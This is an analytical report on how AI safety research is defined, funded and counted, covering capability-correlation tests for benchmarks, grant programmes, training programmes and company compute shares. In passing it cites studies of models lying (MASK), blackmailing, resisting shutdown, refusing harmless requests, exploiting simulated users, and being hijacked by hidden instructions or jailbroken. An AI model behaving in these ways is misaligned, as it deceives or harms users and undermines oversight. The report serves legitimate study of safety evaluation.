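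Whether a calibration benchmark tracks general capability depends on the metric. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and always assigns 90% confidence to its answers, while model B is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have an RMS calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the assigned probability and the outcome, is 0.09 for A and 0.24 for B. Lower is better, so A appears better calibrated, but only because it is more accurate. The Brier score can fairly compare two calibration methods on one model, but it is misleading for comparing calibration across models.

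Ren and colleagues do not object when a benchmark's scores correlate negatively with capability, because nobody can raise such scores just by building a more capable model. But a strong negative correlation does not mean that the benchmark measures something separate from capability. WMDP rates models as safer when they know less about dangerous subjects, and its scores correlate with capability about as strongly as QuALITY's do, but negatively. The test therefore combines the question of whether greater capability would raise a score with the question of whether the score measures something other than capability.

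### The separability criterion

The team proposes that machine-learning research on AI safety should consist of goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". They recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that designers look for measures with a low correlation. They also say companies should not cite scores that rise with scale as progress on safety.

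*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post by the paper's team, argues that problems which shrink as models improve can be left to capabilities researchers, while safety researchers should work on those that will persist. It adds that if AI comes to automate AI research, safety researchers may have little compute and should not use it on goals that amount to making models smarter. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Ren and colleagues more mildly recommend that safety research prioritise metrics that do not correlate highly with scale.

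A simpler alternative would be to keep Hendrycks and Mazeika's test and compare the same model before and after a safety method. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop controlling for capability. Early work on robustness to corrupted images proposed metrics that did so, but later work increasingly used metrics that did not. If greater capability cannot raise a benchmark's score, the benchmark is still useful when people ignore its designers' instructions.

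Under this criterion, a problem can stop being a safety problem. Early language models did worse on TruthfulQA as they grew, because they repeated more human misconceptions, but still larger models reversed the trend. The team would welcome more such changes. Its ideal is a training method that causes as many safety properties as possible to improve along with capability, so that researchers can move on to other problems. The criterion is sensible as advice about what to work on next, but odd as a definition of the field. A method that solved sycophancy for every future model would be a great success for safety research, yet it could also make scores on the sycophancy benchmark correlate highly with capability.

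### Correlation and cause

The test compares finished models, but the dispute is about research, and even excellent safety research can leave the correlation unchanged. If someone invented a method that added ten points to any model's safety score without changing its capability, and every developer adopted it, the models would stay in the same order and a correlation of 0.9 would remain 0.9.

A high correlation also does not prove that capability raises the safety score. One commenter on the forum post pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training. If developers start removing hazardous knowledge from their latest models, WMDP's correlation could become positive. The commenter added that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received extra safety training. A member of the team agreed that correlations do not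 establish causes and may not persist in later models, but defended them as a starting point for identifying which problems will remain.

Safety training is unlikely to be the main explanation for the TruthfulQA and sycophancy correlations. The base models, which have not had the later training that makes chat models helpful and safe, provide a partial check. The TruthfulQA correlation was 0.70 among base models and 0.81 among chat models, and the sycophancy correlation was about −0.66 among base models and −0.67 among chat models.

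A wide range of model release dates can also inflate correlations between benchmarks, because models made many years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives this warning about its *benchmark correlations*, which reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between capability benchmarks.

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of these influences. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for six developers in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They used tests of whether models blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, and whether they resist jailbreaks. The correlations with capability were positive for some developers and negative for others, averaging −0.14 for the fictional scenarios and 0.26 for jailbreaks. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their capability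 scores were similar. These figures are rough, since some developers had only four models in the comparison, but they suggest that safety depends on a developer's choices as well as on the capability of its models.

Even the direction of a correlation can depend on which models are tested. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is meant to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It first puts a model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, then asks it neutral questions about the same fact to establish what it believes. The benchmark counts a model as accurate if its belief is true, and as lying if it contradicts that belief. Across the 27 models tested, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

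The forum post *smarter models lie less* compared MASK scores with three capability benchmarks, using 24 to 28 models for each, and found positive correlations of 0.15, 0.47 and 0.52. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest ran from −0.21 to 0.50, so the true correlation could easily be zero. The post used different models and measured capability by benchmark scores instead of compute, and it mentions the amount of RLHF as a possible hidden cause. It also objects to calculating honesty as one minus the share of lies, because that credits models that dodge the question or have no consistent belief.

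### What a low correlation is worth

Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation with capability "does not necessarily speak to the quality of the benchmark". A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would also have almost no correlation with capability over a large enough sample. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. If the test measures safety reliably, this is evidence that more capable models are not automatically safer, but otherwise it is not.

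Small samples of models also make these correlations unreliable. Wang and colleagues at first found what looked like a trade-off between two safety benchmarks for AI agents, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. One safety measure's correlation with MMLU likewise fell from 0.85 across nine models to 0.16 across 20.

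A stricter test is whether a benchmark predicts bad behaviour elsewhere. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) further trained 11 of the chat models from the 2024 study in three settings with simulated users. Some of these users rewarded harmful encouragement, such as approval for taking up smoking. The researchers checked whether seven safety benchmarks, all of which had low or negative correlations with capability in the 2024 study, predicted which models would learn to exploit such users.

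Most of the benchmarks predicted exploitation poorly. The exception was sycophancy, where a safer score correlated with less exploitation when users asked a general chatbot for advice (−0.87) and, less clearly, when they discussed politics (−0.57), but not when the model acted as a therapist (0.31). Capability predicted exploitation in all three settings, but more capable models exploited users more in the advice and politics settings and less in the therapy setting. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and a benchmark of racial bias, for example, isn't designed to predict exploitation. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a low correlation with capability as evidence that a benchmark measures safety in general.

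Social scientists usually want a new measure to differ from measures of other things (discriminant validity) and agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity). The separability criterion covers only discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined both in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, of which 48 were usable.

The capability benchmarks mostly agreed with one another, but the safety benchmarks often did not, even when they were meant to measure the same thing. Some pairs of bias or refusal benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to one another. The pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not necessarily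 mean the benchmarks are badly made, since a concept such as bias may cover several things.

One of their examples is the accuracy score from BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text does not give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. By contrast, a benchmark of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) was much more closely related to other over-refusal benchmarks than to any capability benchmark they tried.

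How a benchmark was scored also mattered. Tests judged by a language model resembled one another more than tests on the same subject did. This complicates a more optimistic result from Petrova and Burden (2026). *Pressure Reveals Character* tested 24 models on 904 scenarios involving honesty, manipulation, resistance to shutdown and similar matters. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others, which Petrova and Burden take as evidence of a general alignment factor. A single language model judged all the scenarios. Its scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample, but the shared judge could account for some of the correlation between categories, as could capability or the amount of safety training.

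Researchers can adjust for capability and then check whether two safety measures still agree. Wang and colleagues did this with a jailbreak test and AgentHarm, which tests whether an AI agent will carry out harmful tasks. Among 19 models, the correlation after adjustment was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests, so the result supports AgentHarm as a measure of that willingness, not of safety as a whole. The result is still better evidence than a low correlation with capability would be by itself.

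### Problems that improve with scale

A problem can remain serious even if it becomes less frequent as models improve. Suppose the share of answers with a dangerous error falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, while the number of answers people rely on grows a hundredfold. The safety score improves with each new model, but the number of dangerous errors rises tenfold. Ren and colleagues could reply that developers already have good commercial reasons to reduce such errors, and that funders should pay for work that would not happen otherwise. This is a reasonable rule for spending a limited budget, but it does not show that work on the errors is capabilities research.

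It also assumes that improvement will continue without safety researchers. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible reasons why scores on different benchmarks rise together. One deep ability may improve them all, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once. Only the first would justify expecting a safety property to improve without specific effort. If the second is closer to the truth, a high correlation may just mean that people, possibly including safety researchers, have been doing the necessary work.

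In Epoch AI's analysis of newer benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for only about half the variance. A weaker second component separated several OpenAI models from Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at acting as agents but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this slight evidence for separate abilities. This result also means that a benchmark can correlate weakly with general capability because it measures a specialised capability unrelated to safety.

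Some benchmarks may also be poor stand-ins for the research that uses them. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a capability correlation of 0.78, and Ren and colleagues count this against scalable oversight as a safety topic. But GPQA's questions were made hard so that researchers could study how people might get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. A model's own score on the questions does not measure whether such supervision works. Ren and colleagues can fairly reply that much of the work labeled scalable oversight has in practice aimed at better scores in mathematics and question answering.

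A more capable model may also deserve a lower safety score. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that GPT-5 can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. Ren and colleagues allow for this by accepting benchmarks whose scores fall as capability rises. But their advice to design benchmarks uncorrelated with capability could lead a designer to remove the questions on which greater ability makes a model more dangerous.

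## How funders screen proposals and count the field

The correlation test that Ren and colleagues propose requires finished models, but funders have to decide earlier, from a proposal of a few pages. Most of the funders compared here publish a list of safety topics and judge whether a proposal fits it. Few ask how much the work might also advance capabilities.

The programmes vary widely in size. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on technical safety research through its *Request for Proposals* (2025). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) offered $20 million over two years through *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project as a £15 million international fund, with rules set out in *The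 Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks through its SafeBench competition. It also lends researchers time on 256 specialised AI chips, on terms given in *Compute Cluster*.

### What the eligibility rules exclude

| Programme | Key wording | Treatment of capability side effects |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | "benchmarks must clearly delineate safety and capabilities" | Names general capability advances as something to avoid |
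| NSF | Excludes safety gained "primarily as a downstream effect" of better standard performance | Asks where the safety gain comes from, not what else the project improves |
| Open Philanthropy | 21 research areas, each with its own criteria | No general question; a few areas have related conditions |
| Alignment Project | "research which contributes to AI alignment and control" | Topic only |
| Compute cluster | Other topics need "appropriate justification of the impact on ML safety" | Topic only |

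The NSF rule is close to Hendrycks and Mazeika's view that a safety project should get little credit for simply making a model better. A proposal to make a medical-image classifier more accurate is out of scope, even if the team points out that the classifier would then make fewer dangerous mistakes. A proposal to make the classifier flag scans unlike any in its training data is in scope, and remains so if the method also raises accuracy.

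Other public programmes have drawn the line differently. The NAIRR Pilot, which gives US researchers access to advanced computing, devoted its initial call to safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It listed "improving accuracy, validity, and reliability of model performance, while controlling bias" among its research aims, so the team with the more accurate classifier could reasonably have argued that its work qualified.

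Open Philanthropy sets out its conditions in a separate guide to the research areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), short for "technical AI safety request for proposals". Two of them partly serve the purpose of a question about side effects. Applicants who study jailbreaks and similar failures must look for cases where a model competently pursues a bad goal, not cases where it gets confused, because "we expect incompetent failures to resolve over time" as models become more capable. Applicants who want models to do more of their reasoning in readable text must go further "than commercial researchers are already incentivized to do". Both conditions test whether companies would do the work anyway, but a project could meet them and still make models considerably more capable.

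Elsewhere in the guide, Open Philanthropy mostly treats capability as something that a safety method might sacrifice. It would like applicants who propose more transparent model designs to analyse how much harder it would be to reach frontier capabilities with them. It prefers new approaches to aligning superintelligence that have some chance of using compute as efficiently as current methods. A funder has good reason to ask about this alignment tax, since companies are unlikely to adopt a safe design that performs badly, but these questions favour projects that keep capability high. Open Philanthropy even suggests using interpretability to increase capability, by finding and removing the parts of a model that are only "noise" so that evaluators can see the best performance the model is capable of.

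A sensible reason to screen by topic is that a funder can weigh the likely side effects of a whole research area once, with expert advice, instead of relying on each applicant's guess about their own work. The weakness is that projects within an area differ. The compute cluster has supported an automated method for getting past GPT-4's safeguards and a study showing that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn that "B is A", a limitation that capabilities researchers would like to fix.

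SafeBench had the most explicit rule, which the organisers justified as a way to encourage safety progress "without also encouraging general advances in capabilities". The rule is looser than the separability criterion, however, and the results show how much it allowed. Nearly 100 entries competed for eight prizes, according to Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, a 2025 newsletter that also announced the winners. Four of the eight measure things that models can do:

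- Cybench sets 40 professional-level hacking challenges.
- CVE-Bench tests whether AI agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications.
- The Situational Awareness Dataset tests what models know about themselves and whether they can act on it.
- BioLP-bench tests whether models can find and correct errors in biological laboratory protocols.

A generally more capable model would probably score higher on all four tests, but a higher score would not mean that the model was safer. The judges, who marked entries partly on how clearly they assessed safety, could defend the awards by arguing that each test concerns a recognisable danger. On that reading, "delineate" means that a benchmark should make clear which kind of thing it measures. Open Philanthropy took a similar position in another 2025 call, for tests of AI capabilities. It preferred evaluations of specific dangerous abilities,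 such as cyberattack skills, to evaluations of general precursors, such as coding.

### Review, publication and refusal

At NSF, a programme officer reads each eligible proposal, usually with three to ten outside experts. They judge its intellectual merit and its "broader impacts". They also judge whether the applicants have explained what safety means for their system, under what conditions it should hold and how they will check that it does. The officer then makes a recommendation to a division director. Open Philanthropy could observe the process but had no vote.

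None of these criteria concerns capability side effects, though such effects could count in a proposal's favor under the broader impacts criterion. NSF's examples of broader impacts include national security and US economic competitiveness, so an applicant whose safety method would also make American AI products more useful might reasonably mention that as an advantage.

The Alignment Project screened applicants in two stages. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and up to 500 on what they would deliver. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks developing a full proposal with a research sponsor, and a panel that excluded the sponsor assessed it. The five criteria for the first stage were relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionable" results and a team able to deliver. The risks mentioned under feasibility concern whether the project is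 technically and logistically possible.

Here too, usefulness to industry counts in a proposal's favour. UK AISI asked reviewers to consider how the research fits industry or regulatory needs, and some applicants could receive venture capital to develop commercial alignment products. A UK government press release described solving alignment as removing one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust. The government presented this as a benefit, but someone who follows Critch's argument that companies quickly turn alignment advances into products would see it as a worrying side effect.

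The project's backers could also apply their own criteria. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* website lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the backers, and the guidance allows each funder in the coalition to score applications separately. A funder may have asked about capability effects, but an applicant could not have learned that from the published criteria.

A company that gives grants directly may face the same tension. The *Safety Research Grants* call from Thinking Machines, an AI developer, favours methods that are relevant to important problems in model safety and easy to implement and reproduce. Other developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that is easy to use, but any capability gain from it is also easier to copy.

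Funders could instead set conditions on publication, since a finding mostly speeds up other people's work once they can read it. Their publication rules seldom address this problem. NSF requires a summary of each project's results for the general public. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that any restrictions would depend on the project and the funding source, with extra considerations about commercial or sensitive information where venture capital was involved. Open Philanthropy's technical safety call set no conditions on publication.

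SafeBench required entrants to publish their code and data by default, but the organisers would decide case by case whether to release data that dealt with a dangerous capability. The papers, code and datasets of all eight winners are public, including those on hacking and laboratory work. The exception covered only misuse, so it would not have held back a dataset that posed no misuse risk but could help developers train better models.

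Funders refuse proposals for many reasons unrelated to side effects. NSF returns a proposal without review if it lacks a required section or, for larger projects, a plan to experiment on an actual system. Open Philanthropy invited some applicants to revise and resubmit their initial outlines. It set a high bar for three of its 21 areas: transparent architectures, conceptual work on AI risk, and new approaches to superintelligence. It said that in these areas it "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals".

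NSF treats its reviews as confidential, though it sends them to the applicant without the reviewers' names. The other calls do not provide for publishing the reasons for refusals. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often reviewers have turned down a safety proposal because it would advance capabilities too much. Reviewers may well consider this risk even without a formal question about it. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI Governance and Policy RFP* lists "project risks" among the criteria for policy work, so at least one funder evidently finds a broad question about harm practical.

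### Training programmes and the smaller field

Funders also pay to train people, whose later work is even harder to predict than a project's results. Critics worry that courses and fellowships in AI safety give people the skills and contacts to get jobs in capabilities research. Defenders reply that safety is a much smaller field than capabilities, so each person who joins it makes a larger proportional difference.

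One defender illustrated the point with an invented example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If a programme trains 1,000 more people and half of them go into each field, the capabilities field grows by 5% to 10,500 and the safety field by 50% to 1,500, which lowers the ratio to 7 to 1.

To see why the ratio might matter, suppose that building dangerous AI takes 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. Without the programme, this takes 10 years, during which safety researchers do 10,000 researcher-years of work. With the programme, dangerous AI arrives almost six months sooner, after about 9.5 years, but safety researchers have by then done nearly 14,300 researcher-years of work, or 43% more.

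On these numbers, far fewer of the programme's graduates could go into safety and the ratio would still improve. The ratio would stay the same if one graduate in 11, or about 91 of the 1,000, went into safety.

The example makes several assumptions:

- New researchers contribute as much as existing ones, and progress in each field depends on the number of people in it. If compute limits capabilities research more than staff does, the extra 500 people speed it up by less than 5%.
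- The graduates would not otherwise have worked in either field. If the 500 capabilities researchers would have found such jobs anyway, the programme did less harm than the example implies. If the safety researchers would have, it did less good.
- More safety work is worth the lost time. Someone who thinks that governments mainly need more years to prepare may not accept the exchange.
- People with safety jobs advance safety and not capabilities.

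The available career figures are better than the half-and-half split. In one set of figures for MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, 49% of alumni were working or interning on alignment or control, another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and only 1.4% were working or interning on capabilities. A defender of the programme later gave a less favourable ratio of eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities, still far above the break-even point. The same person guessed that one typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though 10 would also be reasonable.

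The assumption about safety jobs is harder to defend. One critic argued that much alignment work makes current models reliable enough to deploy without helping to control much more capable ones, and so mostly speeds up capabilities. If that were true of the work of 400 of the 500 new safety researchers in the example, the ratio would be 10,900 to 1,100, or 9.9 to 1, and the programme would have achieved almost nothing. Whether it is true depends on whether projects such as RLHF count as safety or capabilities research, which is the original dispute.

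An average can also hide a few people with very large effects. Critics of such field-building argue that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk. If so, the effects of founding those three companies could outweigh those of hundreds of ordinary safety careers. Defenders answer that anyone who blames the early efforts for the companies should also credit them with creating a field that had studied the risks for years before most people took them seriously. They add that AI now attracts so much money and talent that a training programme can hardly speed it up as much as the early efforts may have. The second reply is persuasive about new programmes, but it doesn't settle the argument about the early efforts.

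One participant in the same debate, more practically, suggested looking at where a programme sends people. They distinguished programmes that place graduates where incentives favour building more powerful AI from those that place graduates where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. This test could classify two graduates differently even if both have "safety" in their job titles.

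### How definitions change the count

The claim that safety is the smaller field depends on who counts as a safety researcher. In the earlier example of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, reclassifying 500 of the capabilities researchers as safety researchers would change the ratio to 9,500 to 1,500, or 6.3 to 1, even if nobody joined either field or changed their work. That apparent improvement is larger than the one the programme produced by training 1,000 people.

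Disagreements of this size are quite possible because funders differ on whether to include whole topics. NSF excluded research on securing AI systems against adversaries. The Center for AI Safety gave first prizes to AgentDojo, which tests whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads, and to a benchmark of attacks that plant hidden triggers in models. A count that followed NSF's rule would omit many of the people who work on these problems.

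Broader definitions of AI safety also count researchers in other specialties. One researcher's 2025 classification of technical AI safety includes privacy, model theft and watermarking, which marks a model or its output so that the owner can prove its origin. It covers fairness only briefly, as less associated with safety, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition fully includes research on bias.

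Shares of published papers have the same problem. Roytburg and Miller's sample of 102,329 conference papers, described earlier, yields at least three headline figures:

| What counts | Papers | Share of the sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers matching only safety keywords | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| All papers matching safety keywords | 3,483 | 3.4% |
| All papers on safety or ethics | 6,442 | 6.3% |

The largest figure is more than twice the smallest, although all three come from the same papers. An advocate can accurately quote 2.8% to show that safety is neglected, and a conference organiser can accurately quote 6.3% to show that researchers take harm seriously. Neither figure measures effort, since a paper may take a month or several years, and some work never becomes a paper.

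Total funding is hard to count because funders' budgets overlap. Adding NSF's $20 million to Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety would count some of the money twice, because Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the NSF programme. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, sponsored SafeBench and backs the Alignment Project. Its safety grants also determine which outsiders can newly join the Center for AI Safety's cluster, so a single decision by Schmidt Sciences can lead both funders to count the same project among those they support.

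Announced budgets also differ from awards. NSF publicised $10.9 million in grants from its $20 million programme. The Alignment Project launched with £15 million and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. All of that money would normally count as safety funding, including any that ends up making models more capable.

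## How AI companies divide their own staff and compute

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute, including infrastructure, from July to September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The $40 million that Open Philanthropy expected to spend on technical safety research would cover less than half a day at that rate. AI companies can therefore affect the amount of safety research far more than grant-makers can, by setting up teams and giving them compute. They also decide which of their own work to call safety research.

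### Anthropic's three categories

In March 2023 Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay that divided its technical research into three kinds:

- Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks of any sort.
- "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic's examples included RLHF and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
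- "Alignment science" examines whether systems are really aligned, and whether the training methods will keep working on stronger models. It includes much interpretability research.

Anthropic compared alignment capabilities to the blue team in a security exercise, which builds defences, and alignment science to the red team, which looks for holes in them. The scheme classes projects that improve both safety and usefulness as alignment capabilities, and counts them as safety research. A sceptic could accept all three of the scheme's categories and still count alignment capabilities as capabilities research, which would reclassify much of the work of turning a raw model into a product.

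The essay also argued that Anthropic had to build frontier models itself, because some dangers might appear only in very capable systems and some safety methods work only on models that can follow a complicated argument or criticise an answer. Anthropic (2026) repeated the argument in the agenda for its research institute and extended it to research on how AI affects security, the economy and society. One of the company's safety researchers wrote, in a checklist of what the company needed to do, that failing to find enough compute or botching a major training run would damage its safety work too. On this view, almost any capabilities project that keeps Anthropic at the frontier also supports safety.

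Critics reply that several of Anthropic's founders had already used this argument to speed up AI at OpenAI. In 2017 a team under Amodei began training AI agents on human preferences, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. According to Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei then wanted a language model strong enough to discuss human values with people, and the safety researchers trained larger and larger ones. Amodei later argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay their release. For GPT-3, he wanted all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when doctoral students at top American universities considered ten a luxury.

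The group's defence was that another company would soon have done the same. The critics point out that Google, which had invented the underlying technology, did not fully commit until ChatGPT appeared. This is decent evidence that OpenAI made the race start sooner, but it does not show how much sooner, and one critic's figure of at least a few years is a guess. The claim that safety researchers needed larger models could also be true even if building them so early was a mistake.

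### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" in mid-2023, so the amount would not rise as the company acquired more. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. If its total compute grew at that rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would equal about 7% of the total a year later, 2% after two years and less than 1% after three.

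The phrase "over the next four years" was also ambiguous. It could mean that the team would have a fifth of the 2023 compute throughout the four years, or that it would have a fifth of one year's supply spread over four years, an average of only 5%. On the second reading, OpenAI could have left most of it until the end.

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%.

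The accounts agree, although *Fortune*'s sources were anonymous and Leike gave no figure. OpenAI had worded its promise so loosely that a small allocation in the first year would not necessarily have broken it. Alignment research at the company continued after May 2024, but once the team was gone, it became even harder for outsiders to tell which compute should count towards the 20%.

### Anthropic's 6% figure

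The 6% figure mentioned earlier is safety research's share of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development (R&D) from July 13 to 20, 2026. Anthropic published the measurement on September 17, days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Within the part of this R&D that AI drove, the safety share was about 12%, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

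The 12% is safety research's share of the compute used by AI-driven work, not the share of research that AI carried out. Safety research took 6% of all R&D compute, so AI-driven work can have used at most half of the total, since 12% of anything larger would exceed that 6%. If AI-driven work used a quarter, safety research took about 4% of the remaining three quarters.

Anthropic used a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to label its computing jobs. It did not count work as safety research if the work also advanced capabilities, and it left out the separate compute that runs its safety filters. The company therefore calls the 6% figure conservative. Much of the work it called "alignment capabilities" in 2023 presumably advances both, so the figure would exclude it.

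Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the percentage does not measure the company's total effort. A team of ten training a large model may use thousands of times as much compute as a team of ten studying its answers, a difference that a staff count would not show.

Staff counts are becoming less informative, however, because AI is doing more of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from internal records, which it grouped into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were.

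About 30,000 AI agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone, according to a Korean summary of the company's release, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). Agents need compute to run, so a company that assigns compute to safety research is increasingly assigning workers to it too. If this continues, the share of compute that goes to safety will be a better measure of safety effort than it was when people did nearly all the work.

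Outside experts reviewed and criticised the proposed measurement method at a workshop, but they did not check the figures. Anthropic left that to independent evaluators from several organisations, whom it planned to place inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. These evaluators may be unable to publish everything they see, since a company might regard its list of research projects as a trade secret. When METR assessed the speed of Anthropic's research, it kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, and a similar right would be useful here.

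According to the Korean summary, outside verification of the compute figure would require Anthropic to publish its category definitions along with the percentages, and someone to rerun the classifier on a random sample of jobs. The classifier's accuracy matters a great deal when one category is so small. If safety research took 3% of the compute, and the classifier identified all of it but also labelled 3% of everything else as safety research, it would report a safety share of 5.9%, almost double the true figure. Rerunning the same classifier would probably repeat its mistakes, so people would also need to check some of the jobs by hand.

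One week is also a short period for a company that trains very large models. If safety research used 6 of 100 units of compute in an ordinary week, and a new training run then added 50 units, the safety share would fall to 4% without any cut in safety research. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow frontier development.

### What the securities filing adds

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before a planned public sale of shares, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that the parts are interchangeable. Anthropic allocates this pool among research, model development, customers and internal use, and says that demand has historically exceeded supply. The economist Li Gan discusses these passages in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

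If compute is scarce and interchangeable, any compute a company uses for safety research could have been used to train a model or serve a customer. Promising a fixed share to safety would then mean continuing to turn down other uses, some of them profitable. Interchangeable compute would also let Anthropic raise its safety share quickly if it chose to. However, Anthropic's compute is not perfectly flexible. The company buys most of it through commitments lasting several years, and warns investors that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

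Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. A table in the same paper puts those customers' share at no more than 27% to 38%, so the minimum for everything else could be as low as 62%. Even at 62%, most of the compute budget went to uses that bring in no immediate revenue. This spending covers safety research and internal use as well as capabilities research, and may include serving people who use Claude for free.

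The accounts also allow a rough estimate of what the 6% cost. If R&D took 73% of all compute spending and safety research took 6% of that, safety research would have taken about 4.4% of the total. At Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026, that would be roughly $440 million for the quarter, slightly more than the $433 million the company spent on compute in all of 2023. The true amount could be quite different, because this estimate applies one week's percentage to a full quarter and counts all compute not used to serve paying customers as R&D. Still, safety research can receive a small share of a company's compute and cost far more than any of the grant programmes described earlier.

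### Why two companies' percentages cannot be compared

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other frontier developers do not appear to publish a figure comparable to Anthropic's. OpenAI's 20% was a promise of a fixed amount of compute for one research problem, on top of its existing safety work on products such as ChatGPT. Anthropic's 6% is a measured share of one week's R&D compute and covers safety research more generally. The difference between the two percentages is therefore not evidence that OpenAI ever planned to do three times as much safety research as Anthropic.

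Two measured percentages could be just as misleading. Imagine several companies that divide their compute in exactly the same way: 45 units for customers, 46 for capabilities research, 3 for safety research and 6 for work that advances both. They could report very different safety shares:

| What counts as safety | Share of R&D compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety research only | 3 of 55, or 5.5% | 3 of 100, or 3% |
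| Safety research and mixed work | 9 of 55, or 16.4% | 9 of 100, or 9% |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest, although the companies do identical work. Safety filters would add another difference if only some companies counted them. Companies also own different mixtures of chips, and a new chip can do far more in an hour than an old one. Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose how they use all their compute, including idle chips. Because chips differ, they also want companies to publish the ratios they use to convert between chips.

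*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The claim is more plausible for the amount of compute than for its purpose. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but that separating safety research from capabilities research is harder. A training run meant to make a model more honest could look much like one meant to make it better at writing code.

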